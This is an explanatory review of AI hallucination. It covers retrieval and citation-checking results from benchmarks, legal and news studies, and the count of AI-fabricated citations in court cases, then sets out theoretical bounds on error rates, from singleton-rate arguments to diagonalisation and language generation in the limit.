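Ahmed and colleagues gave the models an outdated document every time, so their figures don't show how often old pages mislead people in ordinary use. A web search usually returns several pages, some of which may be newer. In a further test with 50 of the questions, giving the models the relevant dates made little difference. But when the prompt stated when the old advice had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Somebody has to supply that information, though, since an old guideline seldom mentions its replacement. Ranking documents by date as well as relevance reduced failures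 by only 4.6–10.0 percentage points, and only when the dates were reliable.

### Longer answers with citations

HalluHard is a harder test of search than SimpleQA. Fan and colleagues wrote or collected 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. Every question includes an instruction to cite a source for factual claims.

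An automated judge extracts claims from the answers and looks for the cited sources on the web, reading the full text where it can. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or the source does not support the claim. For law, research and medicine, the rate is the share of checked claims counted as hallucinations. For coding, it is the share of responses that contain at least one invention, such as a nonexistent software package or function. The table gives the rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search.

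| | GPT-5.2 (reasoning version), no search | GPT-5.2 (reasoning version), with search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. It did not help GPT-5.2 in law or Opus 4.5 in coding, where rates rose slightly, though the increases were small enough to be due to chance.

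These rates are much higher than the 4.5% of claims that OpenAI found wrong when GPT-5 could search the web. HalluHard's questions are harder, and its standard is stricter, because a true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, which it excludes.

On the research questions, Fan and colleagues counted wrong references separately from claims that the cited source did not support. Search reduced wrong references from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims for Opus 4.5, and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Unsupported claims fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Even with search, both models often cited real sources that did not support their claims.

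Part of the reason is that the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, so they often described papers without having read them in full. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, while Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedias, which are easier to read online. Some of Opus 4.5's lead may therefore come from its choice of sources.

In the subjects that required citations, the error rate also rose with each turn of a conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared later. A model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own mistakes. In coding, the error rate fell with each turn, probably because the follow-up questions became narrower.

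Larger and newer models hallucinated less. Without search, the average hallucination rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, to 71.8% for full-size GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2, all with reasoning switched off. Models released since may well have lower rates than those in the table.

### Legal research tools

Legal database companies adopted retrieval early because their collections already contained the relevant cases and statutes. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University tested commercial tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 legal questions. They counted a response as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). That was better than GPT-4 without retrieval, but a lawyer would still have had to check every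 answer.

Later tests do not show that the problem has gone away. HalluHard took most of its legal questions from the Stanford study, and about a third of the legal claims failed its check even with search. This figure is not directly comparable with the Stanford study's 17–33%, because HalluHard counts individual claims and the Stanford study counts responses. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, GPT-5 did not clearly improve on GPT-4 when both answered from retrieved documents. Neither test examined the current commercial products, which may have improved since 2024. The UNC Law Library cites *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 federal appeals court decision, as an example of the problem continuing.

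### News answers

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, one of the largest international tests of how AI assistants answer questions about news. Professional journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, rated answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

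*AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, a summary by the broadcasting trade body AIB, describes a study in which 45% of AI assistants' answers about news had at least one significant problem. Serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of answers. Major problems with accuracy, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. Some answers had both.

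The 20% figure is the closest to a hallucination rate, although it includes answers that were merely out of date. The 45% figure also includes answers that were true but badly sourced. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the share of any other assistant, but EBU (2025) attributes this largely to poor sourcing.

Even 20% is about four times the rate OpenAI found for GPT-5 with web search, which made a major error in 4.8% of responses. News is probably harder than the average ChatGPT request, because the facts change quickly and old articles stay online. The journalists may also have been stricter than OpenAI's automated checker, and three of the four assistants were made by other companies.

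The assistants had improved somewhat since a BBC study earlier in 2025, although BBC/EBU caution against comparing the results from all the broadcasters directly with that study. Their companion toolkit for developers lists the kinds of failure the journalists found, including invented links, wrong claims about whether a source is available, and stories credited to an outlet that had only republished them. Companies have replaced the models behind these assistants since the BBC/EBU study, so its percentages describe the 2025 versions.

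### Comparing several answers

A consistency check needs no documents. The idea is that a fact the model has learned well should recur each time someone asks for it, while an invented detail is likely to change. SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the model answer the same prompt several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and compares each sentence of the original answer with the other versions. A sentence that the other versions contradict or do not support is more likely to be false.

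One difficulty is that two answers can differ in wording but agree in meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" should count as the same answer. Semantic entropy, a method from researchers at the University of Oxford, therefore groups answers by meaning. It puts two answers in the same group if each one implies the other, as judged by a language model. It then calculates how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

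*H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)*

Here *p(c)* is the share of answers in group *c*, and the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose a model answers a question about someone's birthday ten times. If it gives the same date every time, the entropy is 0. If it gives four different dates, which appear four, three, two and one times, the entropy is about 1.28. If all ten dates are different, the entropy is about 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. A developer chooses a threshold, and the system withholds the answer or warns the user when the entropy is above it.

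When Wei and colleagues asked the SimpleQA questions repeatedly, the more frequent answers were also more likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues tested a mitigation based on agreement between answers as part of their argument about grading.

The method cannot detect an error that the model repeats consistently. A model that has learned from its training text that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis may give that answer ten times out of ten, with an entropy of 0. Combining the method with retrieval does not necessarily help, because if all ten attempts use the same outdated guideline, they will probably give the same outdated advice. The check also takes more computation, since generating ten answers requires about ten times as much as generating one.

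### Checking citations

To verify a citation, a program or person finds the reference in the answer and looks it up in an index, such as a database of court decisions. If the work exists, the next step is to find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the claim. Looking up a reference takes little effort and catches invented works, but it can leave many cases undecided, as *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* found. Judging whether the passage supports the claim is much harder.

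Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took about ten hours. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% of the references and 92.5% of the judgements about content. The automated judge matched the students' joint verdict on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content. SAFE, an older checker, matched it on 81.8% of content. SAFE uses only the short extracts that a search engine displays, so it can miss supporting evidence elsewhere in a document, such as in a table or footnote.

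A program with these error rates is useful for deciding which claims a person should check first. It is not reliable enough to approve an answer on its own, because it would get roughly one content judgement in eight wrong.

A program that only confirms that cited cases exist will miss false descriptions of real cases. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants complained in January 2026 that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and false statements of law. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with an AI tool without verifying its citations, and filed a corrected version. The new version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of real cases.

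### Invented citations in court

In 2023 a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026) writes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material that AI fabricated. The figure comes from a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves.

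The number of recorded cases has grown quickly. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases in 12 countries in May 2025. By June 2026 there were 1,600 from 35 countries, according to the news report *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The latest detailed count, which the software vendor Vaquill took from the database, is 2,184 cases as of 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

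This roughly seventeenfold increase does not show that models now invent citations more often. The count is cumulative, so it would rise even if new cases became rare. Charlotin has also been adding cases faster, with more than 30 in May 2025 and about 145 a month between June and October 2026, but that rate depends on how many people use AI to prepare filings as well as on how often the AI invents something. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working temporarily at firms, said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

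The number of filings with invented citations can rise even as the rate falls, if people prepare more filings with AI. Suppose people prepare 10,000 filings with AI in one year and 2% of them, or 200, contain an invented citation. If they prepare 100,000 the next year and the rate falls to 0.5%, the number rises to 500.

The number of recorded cases also depends on detection. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, not all fake citations. If judges and opposing lawyers check citations more carefully than they used to, they will find more fake ones. The database also relies partly on the public to report cases, so it may grow faster as more people hear of it. Totals also depend on which cases a list includes. A separate British list, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake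 Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 cases in October 2026, but it counts suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

To measure the rate, researchers would have to check every citation in a random sample of filings prepared with AI, but courts do not generally record which filings were prepared that way.

The database shows that invented citations still reach courts, and access to a search engine does not always prevent this. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a November 2026 Guardian report that a senior prosecutor in England had cited a non-existent case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the citation came from an AI answer shown during an internet search.

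### When the source does not contain the answer

Search reduces the number of questions a model has to answer from memory, but the model must still decide what to do when it finds nothing. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.5 failed to answer 43 of every 100 questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 37 of those 43, a hallucination rate of 86%. If web search had let it answer 80% of the 43 correctly, about 9 would have remained. At the same hallucination rate, it would have given about 7 wrong answers instead of 37. Users would have been much better off, even though the hallucination rate had not changed.

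That calculation may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that a model guesses as readily after a failed search as it does from memory. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tested whether models would invent a figure that a long document did not contain. In August 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% on the test's 204 questions, although it rarely abstained on AA-Omniscience, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%. A model can check whether a document contains a figure more directly than it can check its own memory.

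Models do much worse when the document lacks the requested information but contains a plausible substitute. Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff*, a small test from September 2026 by a company that runs a marketplace for AI agents, used pairs of web pages. One page in each pair gave the requested information, such as an item's current price, and the other left it out. Both contained a decoy, such as an old price. When the information was missing, 16 models made it up in 70.7% of cases. Adding an instruction to return an empty value for anything not on the page and not to guess reduced the figure to 20.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, made up 30 answers on 36 pages without the instruction and 6 with it.

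The company ran each model only once, so the differences between individual models mean little, but all 16 improved. The instruction also told the models how to mark a missing value. This may explain part of the improvement, because without that guidance some models may have treated every field as compulsory. The short instruction in the prompt prevented most of the invented values without any retraining, but the models still made up about one missing value in five.

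A model that chooses when to use a search tool has to detect when it needs one. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about real but obscure artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models abstained less often and hallucinated more on the obscure real items than on the invented ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that models learn enough about obscure items in training to encourage a guess, but not enough to answer correctly. If so, a model may not search when asked about rare facts, where searching would help most.

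## Why next-word prediction produces errors about rare facts

Pretraining can lead a model to state falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true. Adam Kalai, now at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala of the Georgia Institute of Technology proved a version of this claim in 2023, and a more general version with two colleagues in 2026. Their statistical argument applies to any model design and gives a minimum error rate that depends mainly on how often facts recur in the training data.

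### Predicting text and stating facts

A program can predict text well and still generate false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses the example "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". A phone's autocomplete program predicts well when it suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna", because people often write such sentences. But if the same program writes whole sentences of this kind by itself, nearly all of them will be false, because there are far more possible lunches than real ones.

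The argument covers only arbitrary facts, which can't be derived from a rule. For example, nobody can work out what Alexa Wilkins ate from what other people ate. But a model can learn the rule behind 572 < 120,523 and apply it to numbers it has never encountered, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors in such comparisons.

Their result applies to calibrated models, where calibration refers to the statements a model writes, not the confidence it expresses. A model is calibrated in this sense if each group of statements that it generates with about the same probability makes up the same share of real text as of the model's output. This does not require the model to separate true statements from false ones. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because a model that gives a group of statements too much or too little probability predicts the training text less well.

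### Estimating how many facts are missing

Real text contains facts that are missing from any finite training set, so a calibrated model must give some probability to statements it has never seen. That probability depends on how many facts are missing, which can be estimated from the training data alone with a simple method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953.

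Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 30 of them belong to species she saw only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that her next bird belongs to a new species is 30 in 1,000, or 3%. The reasoning is that if she removed one record at random, there would be a 3% chance that the rest of her list contained no bird of that species, in which case the removed bird would have been new to her.

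The same count works for facts. Kalai and Vempala call a fact that appears exactly once in the training data a "monofact", and the singleton rate is the fraction of training examples that state one. If half of all posts about people's lunches state a fact that appears nowhere else, about half of future posts will state facts the model has never seen. To match real text, a calibrated model will write unseen statements about half the time. It has no basis for picking out the true ones, so nearly all of them will be hallucinations.

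For at least 99% of training sets, Kalai and Vempala's bound is:

*hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n*

Here *F* is the number of true statements of the relevant kind, *H* is the number of plausible false ones, and *n* is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny if falsehoods far outnumber truths and the training set is large. Kalai and Vempala constructed an almost perfectly calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate, so no general lower bound could be much higher.

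Collecting more text does not necessarily help. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many natural data sets, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once no matter how large the set grows.

### Using a text generator as a classifier

The 2023 result did not cover prompts or abstention. The 2026 *Nature* paper by Kalai and colleagues covers both and connects hallucination to classification, a problem that researchers understand much better. The paper's second half concerns scoring.

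In a hypothetical test, a program has to label texts as valid or erroneous. Half of the texts come from the same source as the training data, which by assumption contains no errors. The other half are picked at random from *E* possible errors. A language model can take this test without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every text. It labels a text valid if that probability is above 1/*E*, and erroneous otherwise.

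Theorem 1 relates the model's performance on this test to its performance as a writer:

*h ≥ 2m − V/E − δ*

The generation error rate, *h*, is the probability that a text the model writes is an error. The misclassification rate, *m*, is the share of test items that the model labels wrongly. *V* is the number of valid texts and *E* is the number of erroneous ones, so *V/E* is small when errors far outnumber valid texts.

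The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration at a single threshold, 1/*E*. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output and the share of the training text to which the model assigns a probability above that threshold. Anyone with samples of both could estimate it by counting how many in each are above the threshold.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining should make *δ* small. Suppose a developer multiplied every probability above the threshold by the same factor, then rescaled all the probabilities to add up to one again. For a factor close to 1, the training loss would change at a rate of *δ*. So if *δ* were not zero, a small adjustment of this kind would lower the training loss, which is the goal of pretraining.

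The proof of Theorem 1 treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. One kind is accepting an error as valid. Each possible error makes up 1/(2*E*) of the test, but the model generates each accepted error with a probability above 1/*E*, more than twice that share. These mistakes therefore add at least twice as much to *h* as to *m*.

The other mistakes are valid texts that the classifier rejects because their probability is too low. Suppose 30% of the training text falls below the threshold. Since only half of the test items are valid, the rejected texts make up 15% of the test. A calibrated model must also generate text from below the threshold about 30% of the time. There are only *V* valid texts, and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/*E*, so together they make up at most *V/E* of the model's output. The rest of the 30% must be errors, again about twice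 the classifier's 15%.

For a single unknown birthday, the bound can nearly equal the true error rate. Suppose a model doesn't know when Mia was born and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below it, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one, and mislabels half of the test. With *m* = 50%, *V/E* = 1/364 and *δ* = 0, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 99.7%. The actual rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

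Suppose the training text always states Mia's birthday, but the model always replies "I don't know" and so never makes an error. All of its output is above the threshold and none of the training text is, so *δ* is 100% and the bound falls below zero. The theorem therefore allows a model to avoid hallucination by abstaining, but such a model would predict its training text very badly.

Theorem 2 extends the result to prompts. The formula is the same, except that *V/E* becomes the largest number of valid responses for any prompt divided by the smallest number of erroneous responses for any prompt.

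### A minimum error rate for birthdays

Theorem 3 applies the reduction to facts that follow no pattern. Each prompt has one correct answer, picked at random from the possible answers, and knowing one answer gives no help with another. The training text sometimes gives the answer and sometimes abstains. Any model trained on *N* examples then satisfies the following bound with a probability of at least 99%:

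*h ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ*

Here *s* is the singleton rate, the share of prompts that appear with an answer exactly once, and *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. The 2 is there because each prompt has two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues prove the theorem in the paper's supplement. If a question never appears with an answer in the training data, its answer cannot have influenced the model, so the proof can treat the answer as if it were drawn after training. On average, a classifier can do no better than chance on such questions, so it gets half of them wrong. Theorem 1 doubles this error rate, which gives the full share of unanswered questions. By the Good-Turing estimate, that share is close to the singleton rate.

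Kalai and colleagues illustrate the result with an example that assumes 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data. The table shows the calculation of the bound for a billion training examples.

| Term | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | assumed | 20.00 |
| Two valid responses, 364 wrong dates | 2 ÷ 364 | −0.55 |
| Sampling error | (35 + 6 ln 1,000,000,000) ÷ √1,000,000,000 | −0.50 |
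| Minimum error rate if *δ* = 0 | | 18.95 |

A perfectly calibrated model would thus state a wrong birthday in at least 18.9% of its responses, if users asked about people as often as the training text mentions them. Any miscalibration lowers this minimum by the same number of percentage points, so a *δ* of 5 points would reduce it to 13.9%. The theorem also guarantees that the lowest error rate a calibrated model could achieve is no more than about 20.0%.

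The 20% is an illustration, not a measurement of any real training set. With a million examples instead of a billion, the sampling term grows to 11.8 points and the minimum falls to 7.7%. The theorem therefore guarantees less about models trained on less data, but this does not mean they make fewer errors.

The theorem uses the singletons only to estimate how many other birthdays are missing from the training data, so it does not require the model to get the singletons themselves wrong. A model could remember all 200 million birthdays that appear once and still have an error rate of nearly 20%.

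Adding "I don't know" answers to the training text would not solve the problem either. If 30% of the text's answers to questions about obscure people were "I don't know," a model could match the text by giving that answer to 30% of such questions and guessing on the rest. It would be calibrated, but most of its guesses would be wrong.

### Country capitals and invented references

Every country's capital appears many times in a large training set, so the singleton rate for capitals is practically zero and the right-hand side of Theorem 3 is negative. The theorem therefore sets no minimum error rate for capitals. Models could still get them wrong for other reasons, but in practice they rarely do. The same is true of Albert Einstein's birthday, but not of the birthday of someone whose dates appear only in an obituary.

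Invented references to books and articles were among the most notorious early hallucinations. They should have been rare by the reasoning above, because authors publicise their work, and even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on a CV, an institution's website and several indexes.

Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to poor representation. The information is in the training data, but a neural network stores it less reliably than a database of titles would. Kalai and Vempala had suggested limited capacity as a possible cause, since a model must also encode many other kinds of information.

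The trigram model, an older type of language model, is an example of poor representation. It predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it cannot reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind", however much text it was trained on. Kalai and colleagues prove that if the two prompts are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time.

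If representation is the cause, better models should invent fewer references. Walters and Wilder found that GPT-4 invented far fewer than GPT-3.5, but the comparison is not decisive because GPT-4 may also have had more training text.

The singleton argument may still explain errors within a reference. Many citations give only the first author's name and "et al.", so the full list of authors may appear far less often than the title. That could be why models in the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues so often gave the correct first author followed by invented co-authors.

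### Testing the theory by repeating facts

Miao and Kearns (2025) controlled how often each fact appeared in the training data and measured the effect on hallucination. Their paper, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, was published in *PNAS* in February 2026. They began with bigram models, which predict each word or entry from the one before. The facts were IMDb film records, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. Each model learned from 10,000 records and then generated 10,000 new ones. A generated record counted as a hallucination if it did not match a true one.

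The hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0% when no facts were singletons to about 50% when all of them were. The 50% figure does not contradict the theory, although a simple reading might predict 100%, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate.

Miao and Kearns then kept the singleton rate fixed and made the models less calibrated by counting some training records twice. Counting 312 of the 5,000 records twice, about 6%, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The effect was largest when singletons were common. It disappeared when the researchers counted every record twice, because that left the relative frequencies unchanged.

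They also trained four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on 10,000 made-up biographies. Each biography gave a name, date of birth, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and lower rates consistently led to fewer hallucinations and faster learning.

The best-known result comes from the smallest T5 model. Miao and Kearns used biographies with a singleton rate of about 28%. They trained the model normally for two-thirds of the run, then repeated 5% of the biographies ten times. Hallucinations fell by roughly 40%. The model completed particular facts, such as a named person's birthday, about as accurately as before the change. Without the repetition, however, the same model kept improving at this task, so repetition left it less accurate than normal training would have.

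Miao and Kearns think repetition works by concentrating probability on facts the model has learned well. The model then generates fewer uncertain statements, among which truths and plausible falsehoods look alike. However, it may bring up the repeated facts too often.

The method was much less successful with GPT-2, whose basic design is closer to that of modern chatbots. Repeating facts late in training increased hallucinations in both GPT-2 models, while repeating them early reduced hallucinations by only 8–10%. Doing both made no difference. Making a model less calibrated therefore does not reliably make it more truthful. This is consistent with the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate, so the actual rate can rise or fall when that minimum is lowered.

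These experiments support the link between singletons and hallucination, but they used small, old models and artificial data. They are also not fully independent of the theory. Miao and Kearns thank Kalai and Vempala for discussions, and the paper lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match the two theorists' initials and affiliations.

Miao and Kearns argue that their results challenge the common practice of removing duplicates from training data. Developers who remove duplicates might still keep some of the benefit of repetition, since other documents that state the same fact in different words would remain.

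### How far the argument reaches

The 2023 version of the theory assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that the documents are independent samples, and that none contains an error. Real training text includes falsehoods, and users ask questions that differ from those in the training data, both of which would probably make hallucination worse. But real documents can also contain several facts, which Kalai and Vempala acknowledge could make models hallucinate less.

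Outsiders cannot easily check the bound for the major developers' models, because the training data are rarely available. Even if they had the data, measuring calibration over the meaning of statements would often take too much computation.

The most important assumption is that facts follow no pattern. This is nearly true of birthdays, but not of many other facts. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, studied chemistry, where known materials give clues about unknown ones. They trained two open-weight models, from OpenAI and Google, to propose chemical formulas with given properties. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once, and tested the models on materials added to a public database after the training examples were collected.

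More singletons led to more correct formulas for these new materials. In a further test of the OpenAI model on unseen materials from the same period as the training data, both correct new formulas and hallucinations increased. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, practically all new statements should have been false. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore drop the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and instead assume a "frontier" of plausible candidates. If each candidate has a 50% chance of being true, a model should make one discovery for every hallucination. For facts with this kind of structure, the singleton rate overstates the minimum error rate.

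The argument does not cover grounded tasks either. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for a model to add unsupported claims to a summary, because the model could check each claim against the document. The argument therefore does not explain why GPT-5's hallucination rate exceeded 10% on Vectara's summary test.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that a model could not avoid hallucination simply by giving up calibration. They keep the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under this assumption, with high probability, nearly all the statements a model produces from outside its training data will be false, whether or not it is calibrated. It can avoid hallucination completely only by producing no new statements. However, their framework counts any statement that the source of the training data would never contain as a hallucination,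 so a correct sum that nobody had written down could count as one.

A model can avoid these errors without learning new facts by abstaining, and post-training can teach it to do so. Kalai and Vempala wrote in 2023 that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. They expected post-training to reduce hallucination but worsen calibration, and OpenAI had already measured a loss of calibration in GPT-4 after post-training. In a December 2025 talk, Vempala said that developers could in principle eliminate hallucination during post-training. OpenAI also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain.

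Results on released models are consistent with this. On AA-Omniscience, GLM-5 gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as GLM-4.7, although its accuracy was slightly lower. GLM-4.7 could therefore have avoided most of its errors without learning any more facts.

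## Arguments that no language model can avoid hallucination

Kalai and Vempala's bound depends on what the training data contain, and a model can escape it by abstaining. Other researchers make broader claims. Some argue that every computer program must hallucinate, or at least every program that tries to cover the full range of valid text. Others attribute hallucination to the fact that language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

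### A set of answers built to contradict every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a program that turns an input text into an output text. It assumes a fixed function, *f*, that gives the one correct output for every input. It counts a model as hallucinating if, however much training the model has had, its output differs from that of *f* on at least one input. This definition applies whether or not the output is plausible or confident, and even if nobody would ever type that input.

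Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Imagine a table with a row for every model and a column for every question. A model gets a separate row for each stage of its training. Now go down the diagonal and, for each question, choose a "correct" answer that differs from the one in the table. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, the result might look like this:

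| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer, by construction | no | yes | no |

Model A is wrong about question 1, model B about question 2 and model C about question 3. The same procedure gives every model in an infinite list a question it gets wrong, provided a program could generate the list. Xu and colleagues point out that all current language models belong to such a list, because their computing time is limited to a fixed power of the input length.

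A small change to the argument gives each model infinitely many errors. The correct answer to question 10, for example, is now defined as one that none of the first ten models gives. The first model is then wrong on every question, the second on every question after the first, and so on. A single model counts as a list of one, so the theorem covers any computable model. Xu and colleagues conclude that no model can remove all its hallucinations by checking its own work.

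The proof is valid, but it starts with a list of models and then defines the correct answers so that they contradict those models. It gives no reason to think that birthdays or court decisions follow such a pattern. The constructed *f* is also computable, so some program outside the original list would answer every question correctly.

Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one, and name real problems that no fast program can solve. One is to list every string of *n* characters that uses only two different characters. For *n* = 20 there are 1,048,576 strings, and the number doubles with each extra character. But a model can reply that the list is too long without saying anything false. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that their result does not explain errors on problems within a model's computing power. Recalling who won an award in 2010 takes very little computation,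 so the theorem does not explain the errors on SimpleQA.

### How abstention avoids the proof

In the 2025 preprint of their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that never hallucinates. It uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator to answer questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3 + 8", and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. Diagonalisation cannot force this program to hallucinate if "I don't know" is always an acceptable reply, because the method works by making a model's answers wrong. Problems that are too hard to compute do not force a model to hallucinate either, because a model that cannot decrypt a message, for example, can say so.

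Xu and colleagues accept part of this reply. They note that a model may refuse any number of questions, and that a model that never answers never hallucinates. But they object that once a model answers a question from outside its training data, some choice of *f* makes that answer wrong. This is true, but the objection is weak, because a calculator also answers sums that nobody entered in advance, and its answers would be wrong only if arithmetic were different.

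They also accept that their main theorem does not apply to models that use outside sources, such as a database or search engine, because these supply information about *f* beyond the training examples.

The database program would make a poor chatbot because it would decline to answer nearly everything people ask. It proves that a system can avoid hallucination completely, but not that a system can do so while answering as many questions as ChatGPT does.

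### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) strengthen the computability result by proving that every possible language model makes infinitely many errors on the same set of correct answers. But they argue that the practical concern is how often users encounter those errors.

Suppose half of all prompts are question 1, a quarter are question 2, an eighth are question 3, and so on. A model that answers only the first 20 questions correctly is wrong on infinitely many questions, but it errs on just one prompt in about a million.

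Suzuki and colleagues prove that a training procedure can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small, whatever the correct answers are. It needs enough training examples, all with correct answers and with prompts drawn from the same distribution as users' prompts. The procedure produces a program that memorises every training prompt with its answer, repeats that answer when a user enters the same prompt, and otherwise returns a blank. With enough examples, the program will have stored nearly every prompt that users enter.

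The number of examples required grows exponentially with the length of the prompts. With only 26 letters and a space, there are about 206 trillion possible texts of ten characters. Suzuki and colleagues show that, without assumptions about the structure of language, no method could do much better in the worst case. They do not recommend rote memorisation for real use.

Their result shows that the diagonal argument cannot explain a high hallucination rate, so if a model is often wrong, the cause must lie in its data or its algorithm. The result does not show that developers can achieve a low rate with the data they have.

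The memorising program's error rate also overstates how often it gives false answers, because Suzuki and colleagues count a blank reply as a hallucination unless a blank is acceptable. By the usual definition, a blank reply is an abstention, so the program never hallucinates, even when it has very little training data and leaves most questions unanswered.

### Learning to generate valid text from examples

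Pretraining supplies a lot of text but labels none of it as false. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) ask whether a learner can produce new valid text after seeing only valid examples. They define a language as an infinite set of strings, which could be all grammatical sentences or, for this section's purposes, all true statements.

An opponent secretly picks one language from a known list of candidates and reveals its strings one by one, so that every string eventually appears. After each string, an algorithm must produce a string that it has not yet seen. Nobody tells it whether its output is valid. The algorithm succeeds if, from some point on, everything it produces belongs to the chosen language.

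Whole numbers can stand in for strings. Suppose every candidate language is a sequence of evenly spaced numbers that continues without end, either upwards from a starting point or in both directions. The opponent reveals 4 and 10. The language could be the even numbers, every third number from 1 upwards, or all whole numbers. The algorithm cannot tell which, but it can safely produce 16, 22 and 28, because every candidate that contains 4 and 10 also contains those.

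Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that an algorithm can succeed for any list of candidates, even an infinite one. This is surprising because Mark Gold proved in 1967 that working out *which* language the opponent chose is impossible for many simple lists.

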